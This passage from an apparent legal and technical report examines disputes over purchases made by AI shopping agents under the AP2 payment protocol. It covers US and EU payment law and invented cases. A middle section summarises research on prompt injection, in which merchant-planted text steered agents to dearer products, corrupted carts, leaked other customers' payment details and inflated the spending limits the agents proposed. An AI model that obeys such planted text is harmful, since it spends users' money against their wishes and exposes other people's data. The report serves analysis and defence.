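Bybit also had unusually good technical evidence. Investigators could examine the altered code because it had been publicly accessible. According to DL News, the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's own. Safe confirmed the findings. Few signers will have a supplier that admits fault within days, or a loss large enough to attract several teams of investigators.

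The woman with the bicycle would have much less evidence if her phone had shown $250 while her key signed $350. Under *Ruiz* and *Fabian*, the shop might need more than a bare record, but if it explained the signing process well, she would have to give the court some reason to doubt that her screen had shown $350. A screenshot, an examination of her phone, or a copy of the app from that day would help. The company that ran the app would hold most of this evidence and might itself be at fault.

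Similar complaints from other customers would also help, since a faulty app rarely affects only one person. But a lack of complaints would prove little if someone had targeted her, because such an attack can leave other customers unaffected, as when Safe's website worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

The $100 difference would probably not make the mandate radically different from the one she saw, so *non est factum* would fail. Her better argument is that she never intended to sign a record containing that figure. She could not argue this if the screen had correctly shown $350 and someone had steered her agent towards the wrong bicycle.

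## Valid signatures on purchases the user did not ask for

At Bybit, the signers approved a different transaction from the one on their screens. An AI agent can go wrong earlier, while it reads product pages, compares offers and fills a cart, because the people who write those pages can influence what it picks. The screen may then show the cart accurately and every signature may be valid, even though the purchase is not the one the person wanted.

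Suppose the woman's agent finds two suitable folding bicycles, for $280 and $340, and buys the more expensive one because of a false statement in the shop's listing. The shop was selling that bicycle at that price, the agent's key signed the checkout, and $340 is under her $350 ceiling. The signed record doesn't show that she could have bought a suitable bicycle for $60 less.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published what appear to be the first tests of this weakness in AP2. They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and gave it one task, to find outdoor basketball shoes. When they planted hostile text in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. In ten more trials, a malicious user tried to obtain another customer's data and succeeded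 twice. Ten trials of one task are too few to estimate how often such attacks would work, but they show that AP2's signatures did not prevent the attacks.

### Three failures in AP2's sample agent

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports larger tests, run in September on Google's unmodified sample software for AP2. The user, the agent and the wallet were all honest, and the only hostile element was text a merchant had written. The customers and their cards were fictional. The tests used the sample agents' default small Gemini models or the newer version that replaces them.

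| What the merchant's text caused | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (78.6 to 95.7) |
| The signed cart did not match the shop's listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42.3 to 68.8) |
| The agent chose a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63.4 to 81.4) |

The lookups exposed labels such as a card's brand and last four digits, not full card numbers. A cart counted as corrupted if it contained an item the shop had not displayed, a changed price, or a total that did not equal the sum of its lines.

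The researchers improved their wording over three rounds, and the first two rates come from the last one. In the first round, the lookups succeeded in 32 percent of trials and the corrupted carts in 14 percent. The final rates therefore indicate what a persistent attacker could achieve against these models, not how often an ordinary shopper would run into the problem.

In the first two failures, the merchant's text gave the agent an instruction, which developers can train a model to ignore. In the third, the text only made a factual claim about the products. An agent can't ignore everything a seller claims, because only the seller knows what is in stock.

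Louck and colleagues tried the third attack on 17 Google models, and it succeeded in 23.3 to 73.3 percent of trials, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate and its successor had the highest, so upgrading would have made the problem worse. Paying for a larger model did not reliably help either, as Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more expensive product in 61.9 percent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 41.1 percent.

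Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave way in only 1.2 percent of cases. Otherwise, it checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can evidently learn to verify a seller's claims, but a shop or card company that receives a mandate cannot choose which model the buyer's agent uses.

The researchers reported the first failure to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug. When they wrote their paper, the failure still occurred in the sample software, and their reports on steered choices were under review.

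### Why only some failures leave a trace

Suppose the shop's page lists the two bicycles at $280 and $340. If the signed cart contains the second one at $360, or adds a lock the page never offered, anyone with a copy of the listing can find the discrepancy by comparing it with the cart. AP2 does not require that comparison. Its mandates tie the purchase to the checkout the shop signed, and a dishonest shop can sign a checkout with the wrong price.

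Louck and colleagues designed a defence, A-VIP, that saves each displayed product and price and rejects any cart that does not match. The checks use only arithmetic and identity comparisons, so they do not depend on the merchant's wording. They caught all seven kinds of cart corruption the researchers defined, without rejecting honest carts. For the lookups, A-VIP no longer lets the agent name the customer. The wallet identifies the customer from the login session, so the agent cannot ask about anyone else.

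When the agent has merely chosen the $340 bicycle, the cart matches the listing exactly, and no field records why the agent chose it. The structural checks correctly accepted all 68 carts in which the third attack had succeeded, because an honest customer who wanted the more expensive bicycle would produce the same cart.

A-VIP therefore handles steered choices by asking the user to confirm the extra spending whenever the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted honest shoppers. Among 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the 8 that stated one.

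Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the rule, in which a budget counts as approval to spend up to that amount. On that reading, the woman's $350 limit counts as approval for the $340 bicycle, so she gets no prompt, whereas a shopper who set no limit would get one. Elsewhere they say that more expensive products under a generous budget would still go to the user for confirmation, but they do not reconcile the two statements. They acknowledge that the rule misses a steered choice that costs no more than the alternative, and that it depends on the user reading the prompt.

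### Do limits contain the damage?

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that hostile text can mislead any agent into picking a malicious product or making a poor purchase. It says that the merchant's signature protects the offer, and that checks against the user's limits keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded".

The merchant's signature does not help if the merchant wrote the misleading text. Limits can help, but only if someone sets them. The main tests used AP2's sample agent for users who are present, which set none. The accompanying software treats an empty list of limits as always satisfied.

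A user who is present may still need limits, although a defender of the sample could say that approving the finished purchase herself is enough. She may well notice an extra item or a plainly wrong price. But the screen shows her the $340 bicycle and not the $280 one the agent passed over, so looking carefully will not reveal the better choice. Limits could not have prevented the lookups of other people's payment details, which happen before any mandate exists.

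The sample agent for absent users sets a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues did not test whether that agent resists steering in live use, but they applied its two kinds of limit to corrupted purchases they had collected from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 payments that would have gone to the wrong recipient, and a ceiling set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated totals. The ceiling allowed all 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the total had not changed. It rejected all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but a looser ceiling would have let them through unless another check stopped them.

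AP2's claim is largely right if it is about money. With a $350 ceiling and a list of approved shops, a manipulated agent cannot pay $3,500 or send the money to a stranger. But shoppers usually set a ceiling above the price they hope to pay, and a seller can steer an agent into paying more, up to that ceiling. If a suitable bicycle costs $280, the woman could overpay by $70. If the agent buys one she can't use or return, she loses the whole price.

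According to AP2, limits also let a recipient verify that the checkout and payment "match the User's intent". That overstates what limits can verify, because the bicycle she wanted and the one her agent bought because of a false claim would both satisfy the limits.

### When the limits themselves are wrong

A spending limit protects the user only if it is the one she meant to set. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a case in which the user approves a higher one. She asks for one camera at no more than $50. Manipulated information reaches the agent before it drafts the mandate, and the agent proposes limits that allow $80 and do not restrict who receives the money. The screen shows the $80 limit with a misleading reason for it, and the user approves. The shop then charges $80 for the same camera. The payment passes every check because the software enforces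 the signed limit and has no record of the $50 limit.

They propose fixing this by having the screen show the exact maximum, clearly indicate when the mandate names no payee, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The last step works only if the user, not the agent, gives the screen that limit.

The camera purchase was one of five demonstrations in a wider review of AP2. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol. In ten, the mandate comes to mean something the user did not intend. Nine concern records that software attributes to the wrong signer, 13 concern untrustworthy software or services, and nine concern transaction data that somebody has reused or mismatched. The other seven are gaps in the evidence, such as a signed record that names only the marketplace when a hidden seller set the price and terms.

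Eight of the 48 threats scored "high" in at least one type of deployment. The score averages a conventional severity rating with a rating for risks that agents add, both out of ten, and reduces the result by 3 percent because the attacks are demonstrations and not known incidents. Manipulating what an agent reads before it drafts a mandate scored 8.3 and 6.5:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

The High severity band begins at a score of 7. One person assigned the original scores, but eight other raters independently assessed a sample of 25 threats, and their ratings led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. The scores seem reproducible, but they do not measure how often anyone carries out these attacks. The researchers also had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed.

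Aviv and colleagues assume that no language model runs AP2's trusted surface, but they treat faithful display of the mandate as a security requirement that each deployment has to meet. The threats they consider include a screen whose summary differs from the signed data. They also do not assume that the limits in a mandate represent what the user wanted, even when every recipient enforces them correctly. A company that relies on a mandate in a dispute would therefore need other evidence that the display was faithful and that the limits matched the user's wishes.

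### Purchases within the limits that people would not have approved

Agents also buy unwanted things when nobody is attacking them. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave 16 language models a series of shopping decisions, changing one feature of the offer at a time. With neutral or permissive instructions, the price made hardly any difference as long as it was below the user's ceiling. The models bought in 91 to 99 percent of cases, whether the price was 12 percent of the ceiling or 90 percent. At 120 percent of the ceiling, they almost never bought.

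The models also bought 89 percent of the time when the product was a poor match for the user's taste. Under the most permissive instructions, they held back from only 17 percent of non-returnable clothing purchases and 10 percent of non-refundable hotel bookings. An agent with similar instructions would probably buy despite a 20 percent return charge.

For comparison, 15 people played the shopper and chose the furthest step they would let the agent take without asking. Even when the product suited them, the price was normal and returns were possible, they ruled out an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. In most of those 37, they wanted the agent to ask first. They were not spending their own money, often disagreed with one another, and had not chosen, as the woman had, to let an agent buy while they were at work. Their answers are weak evidence of whether she authorized her purchase,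 but they suggest that a price ceiling is a poor summary of what people want an agent to do.

When Shimizu and colleagues added a short list of one person's own conditions, such as asking before any purchase that could not be returned, all 16 models made fewer purchases that the person would not have allowed. The share of such purchases fell by an average of 35 percentage points. The agent still went ahead in 11 to 48 percent of the cases in which it should have stopped or asked, depending on the model.

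Ordinary advertising can also change an agent's choice within the limits. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) describes tests in which models chose between two nearly identical products, one of which carried a sales claim, such as a large number of satisfied customers. The researchers raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six kinds of claim each led models to choose the product at least 95 percent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. At the top of that range, a $280 bicycle could cost almost $340 before the model stopped favouring it. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an old model, so current agents may respond differently.

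Buecheler and colleagues do not call this effect irrational, because a product's popularity can be useful information. People also respond to best-seller labels, and they still have to pay for what they buy. It would be odd to release the woman from a purchase because her agent believed an honest advertisement. She has a much better complaint if the advertisement was false, and to make it she needs to know what the agent read.

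### What the agent was shown

A shop's page can cause a dispute by leaving something out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent with a fixed budget that wants to book three nights at a resort. The page gives a nightly rate and says the rate includes a mandatory charge, but does not mention tax. The agent has read everything on the page about those dates and still can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. If it books and the bill is too high, the dispute may depend on what the page showed and what the agent accepted.

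AP2's mandates do not preserve that page. They contain a hash of the final checkout, which might show that the woman's agent bought a $340 bicycle but not that a $280 one was on offer. The listing that A-VIP saves would show both prices, but not the false statement that changed the agent's choice, because it records only products, prices and currencies. To show that statement, she would need a copy of the page as it was that day, perhaps from the agent company's logs. She could then argue that the seller misled her agent, much as the cleaners' assistant misled the customer in *Curtis*. Without the copy, she has little evidence against a seller who can produce a valid signature on a purchase within her limits.

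## Deciding a disputed signature, step by step

A buyer who disputes an agent's purchase may have a claim against the shop that took the money, the bank or card company that paid it, or the company that supplied the agent. Different law governs each claim, so she can lose against the shop and still get a refund from the card company. The questions about the signature are largely the same in every case. Taking them in order helps because a failure on an early question can make the later evidence irrelevant.

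| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does this type of signature allow approval in advance? | The statute, court rule or contract that requires the signature | The signer had to have personal knowledge, make the decision or keep sole control of the key |
| Did the person intend to sign? | The instructions to the agent and the wording of the approval screen | The person approved something else, such as a login |
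| Was it the person's act? | The record that names the agent's key, and an explanation of how the person approved it | The company has a signature but cannot explain how it was made |
| Did the agent stay within the mandate? | The open and closed mandates, the checkout and the receipts | The purchase broke a limit, came too late or used the same mandate twice |
| Did the screen match the signed data? | A log or signed copy of the displayed text, and the version of the app | The screen showed another amount, payee or product, or nobody can establish what it showed |
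| Who bears the loss? | The payment method, the date of the complaint and what happened to the goods | The buyer complained too late or used the goods |

Checking the mandate comes before checking the display because a purchase that breaks the signed limits is outside the agent's authority, whatever the screen showed. If the purchase fits the signed limits, the buyer needs to know whether the screen showed her the same limits.

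Most of this evidence is easier to keep at the time than to find later. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises them to record who runs an agent, who asked it to act, what that person allowed and whether the request stayed within those limits. He would treat a valid login as evidence that someone controlled the account, not as proof that a human acted, because an agent may work inside the customer's own browser.

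### Errors in automated transactions

Section 10 of UETA covers a change or error in an electronic record as it passes between the parties. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of a buyer who means to order 100 widgets. It is a change if she orders 100 but her computer system turns the order into one for 1,000, and an error if she types 1,000 herself.

If the parties agreed on a security procedure to catch such problems and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of the wrong record, provided the procedure would have caught the problem. Suppose a supplier has agreed to confirm any order above 500 widgets with the buyer but ships 1,000 without asking. The buyer can cancel if she followed the procedure, because the supplier was in the best position to prevent the mistake.

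A separate rule protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as a shop's automated checkout. The individual can avoid the resulting record if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and must not have used or benefited from it. No contract can take this right away, but a shop can prevent such claims by showing a confirmation screen before it accepts the order.

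Some commentators think this rule also covers mistakes by the buyer's own agent. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads UETA as letting people out of an agent's transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood agree in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, giving the example of a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They advise agent companies to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final, partly because a customer who could have corrected the order but didn't has arguably adopted it.

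The statute is narrower than that, covering only an error "made by the individual". The official comment treats a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under the agreed security procedure or the ordinary law of mistake. Comments do not bind courts, but this one follows the text closely. The wider reading is more plausible if the buyer mistypes a limit into the agent company's app, because she has then made her own error while using another person's program. But the screen where she approves the limits probably counts as her opportunity to correct the error.

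Most agent errors fall under the law of mistake. Under section 153 of the contracts *Restatement*, a party can undo a contract because of her own mistake if it concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect that hurt her, and was not a risk she bore. In addition, either the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

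Stern and Greenwood imagine a customer who needs a room for a conference in Paris, Texas, but her agent books one in Paris, France. If the agent left the hotel a note about the Texas conference, the hotel arguably had reason to know of the mistake. They also ask whether agents are so well known to be unreliable that customers accept the risk by using them. Section 154 gives a seller some support for that argument, because it puts the risk on a person who knows she has limited knowledge but treats it as sufficient. A customer who lets software buy things she has not seen comes close to that description.

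### American rules for credit cards

The buyer's claim against her card company depends on federal payment law, not on whether she has a contract with the shop. The main rule for credit cards is in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation Z, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. A use of the card is "unauthorized" if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. She then owes at most $50, or nothing if the person used only her card details to order online.

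The official commentary is much harsher on cardholders who hand over access. A cardholder who gives her card to someone, such as a relative or coworker, is liable for that person's charges even if they exceed the authority she gave. She stops being liable for new charges by that person once she tells the card company that the person may no longer use the card.

*Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) shows how costly this can be. A company let a contractor's employee buy fuel with its card but told him not to use it for chartered flights, and he charged about $89,000 in fuel for such flights. The company had to pay because the fuel sellers didn't know about the restriction and could reasonably believe he had authority. A mandate differs from that private instruction because the payment companies receive the limit along with the payment.

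Paying without complaint can also create authority. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (D.C. Circuit, 2004), an employee had obtained a card on her employer's account without permission. The employer kept paying bills that listed her charges, and the court held that these payments gave her apparent authority for later charges. A customer who lets her agent overspend for several months and pays every bill may likewise give it apparent authority to keep doing so.

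A card company that wants to hold a customer liable must reasonably investigate her claim. It may compare the disputed charge with her past purchases and check where the goods went, but it may not require a statement under penalty of perjury. The delivery address is weaker evidence than usual in a dispute about an agent, because an agent that has exceeded its limits still sends goods to the customer's home, while a thief tends to send them elsewhere.

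Credit card customers can also dispute a charge, even if they authorized it, when they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. They normally have to write to the card company within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), expects people who merely dislike an agent's choice to present their complaint as this kind of dispute. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and processors may penalize or drop merchants that have too many disputes. Large merchants can pass the risk to the agent company by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

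### American rules for debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' bank accounts. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. If that person exceeds the authority she gave, the consumer is "fully liable".

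She is much better off if the transfer counts as unauthorized. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, she owes at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report a transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, but only through later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

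*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a consumer who learns on Monday that someone has stolen her card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She owes $50 of the first transfer. She also owes $450 of the second, because an earlier report would have stopped it. Carelessness does not increase these amounts, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. If a transfer did not involve a card or code, she owes nothing for it as long as she reports it within the 60 days.

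So she could lose nothing or the full $600, depending on whether she gave somebody access. Neither regulation explains how this rule applies to an AI agent, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank can argue that she bears the loss because software is only a tool, so she started the transfer herself. It can also argue that she bears it because she gave access to an organisation, the company that runs the agent.

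The customer's best reply is that she never gave the agent general access. Under AP2, her wallet checks her limits, then releases a payment token for one purchase. She could argue that she authorized access only up to those limits, and that the bank's side released the rest.

Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" in the banks' favour, but Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, says the existing rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Goodwin's view fits a customer who typed her bank password into an agent. It is less convincing when the payment companies had a limit they could read and let a larger payment through. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, found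 no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

Businesses have less protection. Goodwin explains that a bank and its business customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payments under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A company whose agent can complete that procedure alone should therefore set payment limits at the bank as well as in the agent.

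### European payment law

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If she denies consenting, Article 72 requires the payment provider to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no fault in its own service affected it. A record that someone used her card or app is not necessarily enough to prove she authorised the payment. Under Article 73, the provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

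A customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. She bears the full loss if she acted fraudulently or broke her security obligations deliberately or through gross negligence. A customer who gave an agent her bank password against the bank's terms therefore risks more than one who approved a limited mandate.

Article 76 also allows refunds of some payments that the payer did authorise. It covers payments started by or through the payee, including ordinary card purchases. The payer can recover the whole amount if her authorisation did not specify an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract with the provider and the circumstances. She has eight weeks from the date of the charge to ask for the refund, and the provider can require her to prove that she meets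 these conditions.

Suppose someone leaves her card details with a car rental company and later finds a €900 charge for a small scratch. Article 76 may help her because she agreed to pay for damage without knowing the amount. An open mandate also lacks an exact amount, but the agent later signs a closed mandate that has one. Whether Article 76 applies may depend on which mandate counts as the payer's authorisation, and the directive, which predates such agents, does not settle this. Even if the article applies, a buyer who approved a ceiling of €350 can hardly call a €340 charge unexpected.

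The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation and a new directive. Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted both texts on 29 October by 27 votes to none. As of 2 November, the European Parliament still had to approve them at second reading, so neither was law. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the regulation's measures will take effect 18 to 21 months after publication. Even if the EU publishes the regulation early in 2027, the 2015 rules on refunds will probably govern purchases by agents until mid-2028.

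PwC Legal (2026) lists mandatory transaction monitoring and a refund right for impersonation fraud among the main changes. The refund right is for victims of criminals who pose as their payment provider, so it would not obviously help a buyer whose agent acted on a shop's false description.

### New rules for agent payments

Britain still uses regulations based on the EU's 2015 directive, but it is considering changes. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the Financial Conduct Authority would consider whether agents' payments need new or different regulation. In July, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*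 (2026). It did not change who bears a loss.

Card networks have moved faster. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Companies that comply will probably avoid network fines, but a customer can still sue them if an agent exceeds its authority.

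In April 2026, American Express launched what the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes as the first card-network protection for purchases by agents. A network can offer customers more protection than the law requires, so anyone with a dispute should check the card's terms as well as the regulations.

### An invented example with running shoes

The following case is invented. A man in the United States wants a pair of running shoes. His agent drafts a mandate that limits the purchase to one pair, at most $120, from either of two named shops, within 24 hours. The mandate also lists the product codes of the running shoes that both shops sell. He approves these limits in the agent company's app and goes to bed. The agent will pay with his credit card.

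Six hours later, the agent buys the shoes he wanted for $118 from one of the two shops. The records prove that someone using his phone approved the limits, that the agent's key signed the checkout, and that the purchase met every limit. He owes the $118. If he changes his mind, neither UETA nor the rule on unauthorized charges helps him, because nobody made a mistake and the agent had authority.

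He may still be able to return the shoes under the shop's policy. A buyer in the EU or the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. In March, the UK's competition authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to the Payments Association. The United States has no comparable federal right for ordinary online purchases, so the main doubt there concerns any unusual term the agent accepted.

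The agent accepts a price of $139 and the payment goes through. The open Payment Mandate has a maximum of $120 and the closed one is for $139, so the agent exceeded its authority. The records also help identify who should have stopped the payment. Under AP2, that is the wallet and, where it takes part, the card network. The shop may never have seen the $120 limit.

He has a good complaint against the company that released the money, but no AP2 rule makes that company pay. The shop can argue that a hidden limit should not undo its sale. The card company can rely on the commentary about a person who exceeds the authority a cardholder gave. He can answer that an AI agent is not a person in the ordinary sense, and that the payment side could see his limit. His answer seems fairer, but no American regulation clearly adopts it.

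What he does with the shoes matters more than the extra $19. If he wears them, he has benefited from the charge, so it no longer fits Regulation Z's definition of unauthorized use, and he has probably ratified the purchase. In the EU, he could argue that he never consented to a payment above the limit. If that argument succeeded, he would be entitled to a refund of the full amount.

**An unwanted pair at $118.** He had told the agent that he has wide feet, but text on one shop's page leads it to choose a narrow pair. Every check passes, as in the steering experiments, because the shoes are on the list and cost less than $120. The records prove that the agent was allowed to buy this pair, but not why it did.

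His card company can treat the charge as authorized. Regulation Z's commentary counts transactions that a person "otherwise initiated" through fraud as unauthorized, and he could argue that the shop in effect initiated this one. But that would stretch the wording, since the agent initiated the purchase and he had given it that task.

His claim against the shop depends on what the text said. If the page falsely described the shoes as wide, they were not what he agreed to buy, and he can dispute the charge on that ground. He may also be able to undo the contract for misrepresentation, although courts have yet to settle whether a buyer relies on a statement that only his software read. If the text was instead a hidden instruction to rank this pair first, the shop behaved worse, but he has a weaker claim that it failed to deliver what it promised, because the shoes may match their description.

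Under Regulation Z, a cardholder can also sometimes raise his complaint against a shop as a defence against the card company and withhold what he still owes on the purchase. He must have tried in good faith to settle with the shop, and the purchase must exceed $50. It must also have taken place in his home state or within 100 miles of his address, unless the card company has certain close ties to the shop. State law determines where an online sale took place. For any of these claims, he needs a copy of the page and the agent's log from that night.

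In this last version, he wants a limit of $100 instead of $120. The app displays $100, but the record it produces for signing contains $1,000. While he sleeps, the agent buys a limited edition for $940. In the records, this looks like an ordinary purchase within the limit, and only evidence of what the screen displayed can show that it exceeded the limit he wanted.

The case resembles the order for 100 widgets that became 1,000. But the app changed the figure before the signature, so AP2's checks would not have detected the change, and the rule about agreed security procedures does not let him avoid the sale. Under the law of mistake, he would have to show that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable or that the shop had reason to know of the error, but the shop may know only that somebody bought expensive shoes. His stronger argument is that he never intended to sign a record containing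 $1,000.

The outcome of his dispute with his card company could depend on why the app changed the figure. If a criminal altered the app, he can argue that fraud made the charge unauthorized, which would limit what he owes to $50. If a programming error changed the figure, nobody defrauded him, and the card company could argue that the agent acted with the authority in the signed record. If that argument succeeded, he would owe up to $890 more, even though he saw the same false screen. His history of buying $100 shoes would support his account in the card company's investigation.

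A European buyer would be in a better position because the signed record would not necessarily prove authorisation. If his bank ran the faulty screen, Article 72 would also require it to account for the fault in its own service. That requirement might not apply if the agent company ran the screen. He could also try Article 76, since a €940 charge is far more than a person who saw a €100 limit could expect, but he would need to prove what he saw.

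In fairness, the company that ran the screen should bear this loss, but its terms of service may put all responsibility on the user. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that such sweeping disclaimers may be unconscionable and therefore unenforceable. Without a statute that assigns the loss, the user may have to sue to recover it.

### Getting the records and finding someone to decide

All four outcomes depend on records that somebody kept. AP2 sets out how to verify those records in a dispute. The examiner recomputes the checkout hash, checks both mandates again, and confirms that each receipt matches its closed mandate. But the specification does not cover how to resolve the dispute, how long companies must keep the records, or how to obtain them.

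The lack of rules on access could be a serious problem for the shoe buyer. His card company may have the Payment Mandate but not the Checkout Mandate, which only the agent and the shop are likely to hold. The shop has little reason to volunteer a record that hurts its case. AP2's designers suggest that software could use the transaction number in the Payment Mandate to request the missing record automatically, but have not specified how. A buyer should therefore download the mandates, receipts and conversation as soon as he sees a problem.

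Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also leaves out dispute resolution, which the American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol is meant to provide. Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent* describes the protocol as the merchant's side of the record. The protocol stores a hash of the merchant's terms and a separate record that both parties agreed.

When an AP2 checkout contains only a link to the terms, a hash of them would help the shoe buyer show whether they included a return charge when his agent bought the shoes. The documentation also proposes that, along with financial limits, users sign legal ones, such as which terms of service, types of dispute process and jurisdictions they will accept. An agent could then reject a shop whose terms its user had ruled out.

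At the protocol's fourth level, a shop's terms specify a dispute process, such as arbitration under the association's commercial rules, and an address where software can file a claim. The documentation calls the combined records "a complete evidentiary foundation for arbitration". That may be true for the $139 charge, where the mandates contain the contradiction. But the listed records do not include what the agent read or what the screen displayed, so they are incomplete for the disputes over the narrow shoes and the $940 charge, which depend on that evidence.

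Anyone using the protocol also cannot assume that the buyer agreed to arbitrate. His agent accepted that term with the others while he slept, so he can dispute it on the same grounds. The shop would then need the proof of attribution that was missing in *Ruiz* and *Fabian*. Some countries also limit arbitration terms regardless of who accepts them. In the UK, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less, which would cover every version of the shoe purchase.
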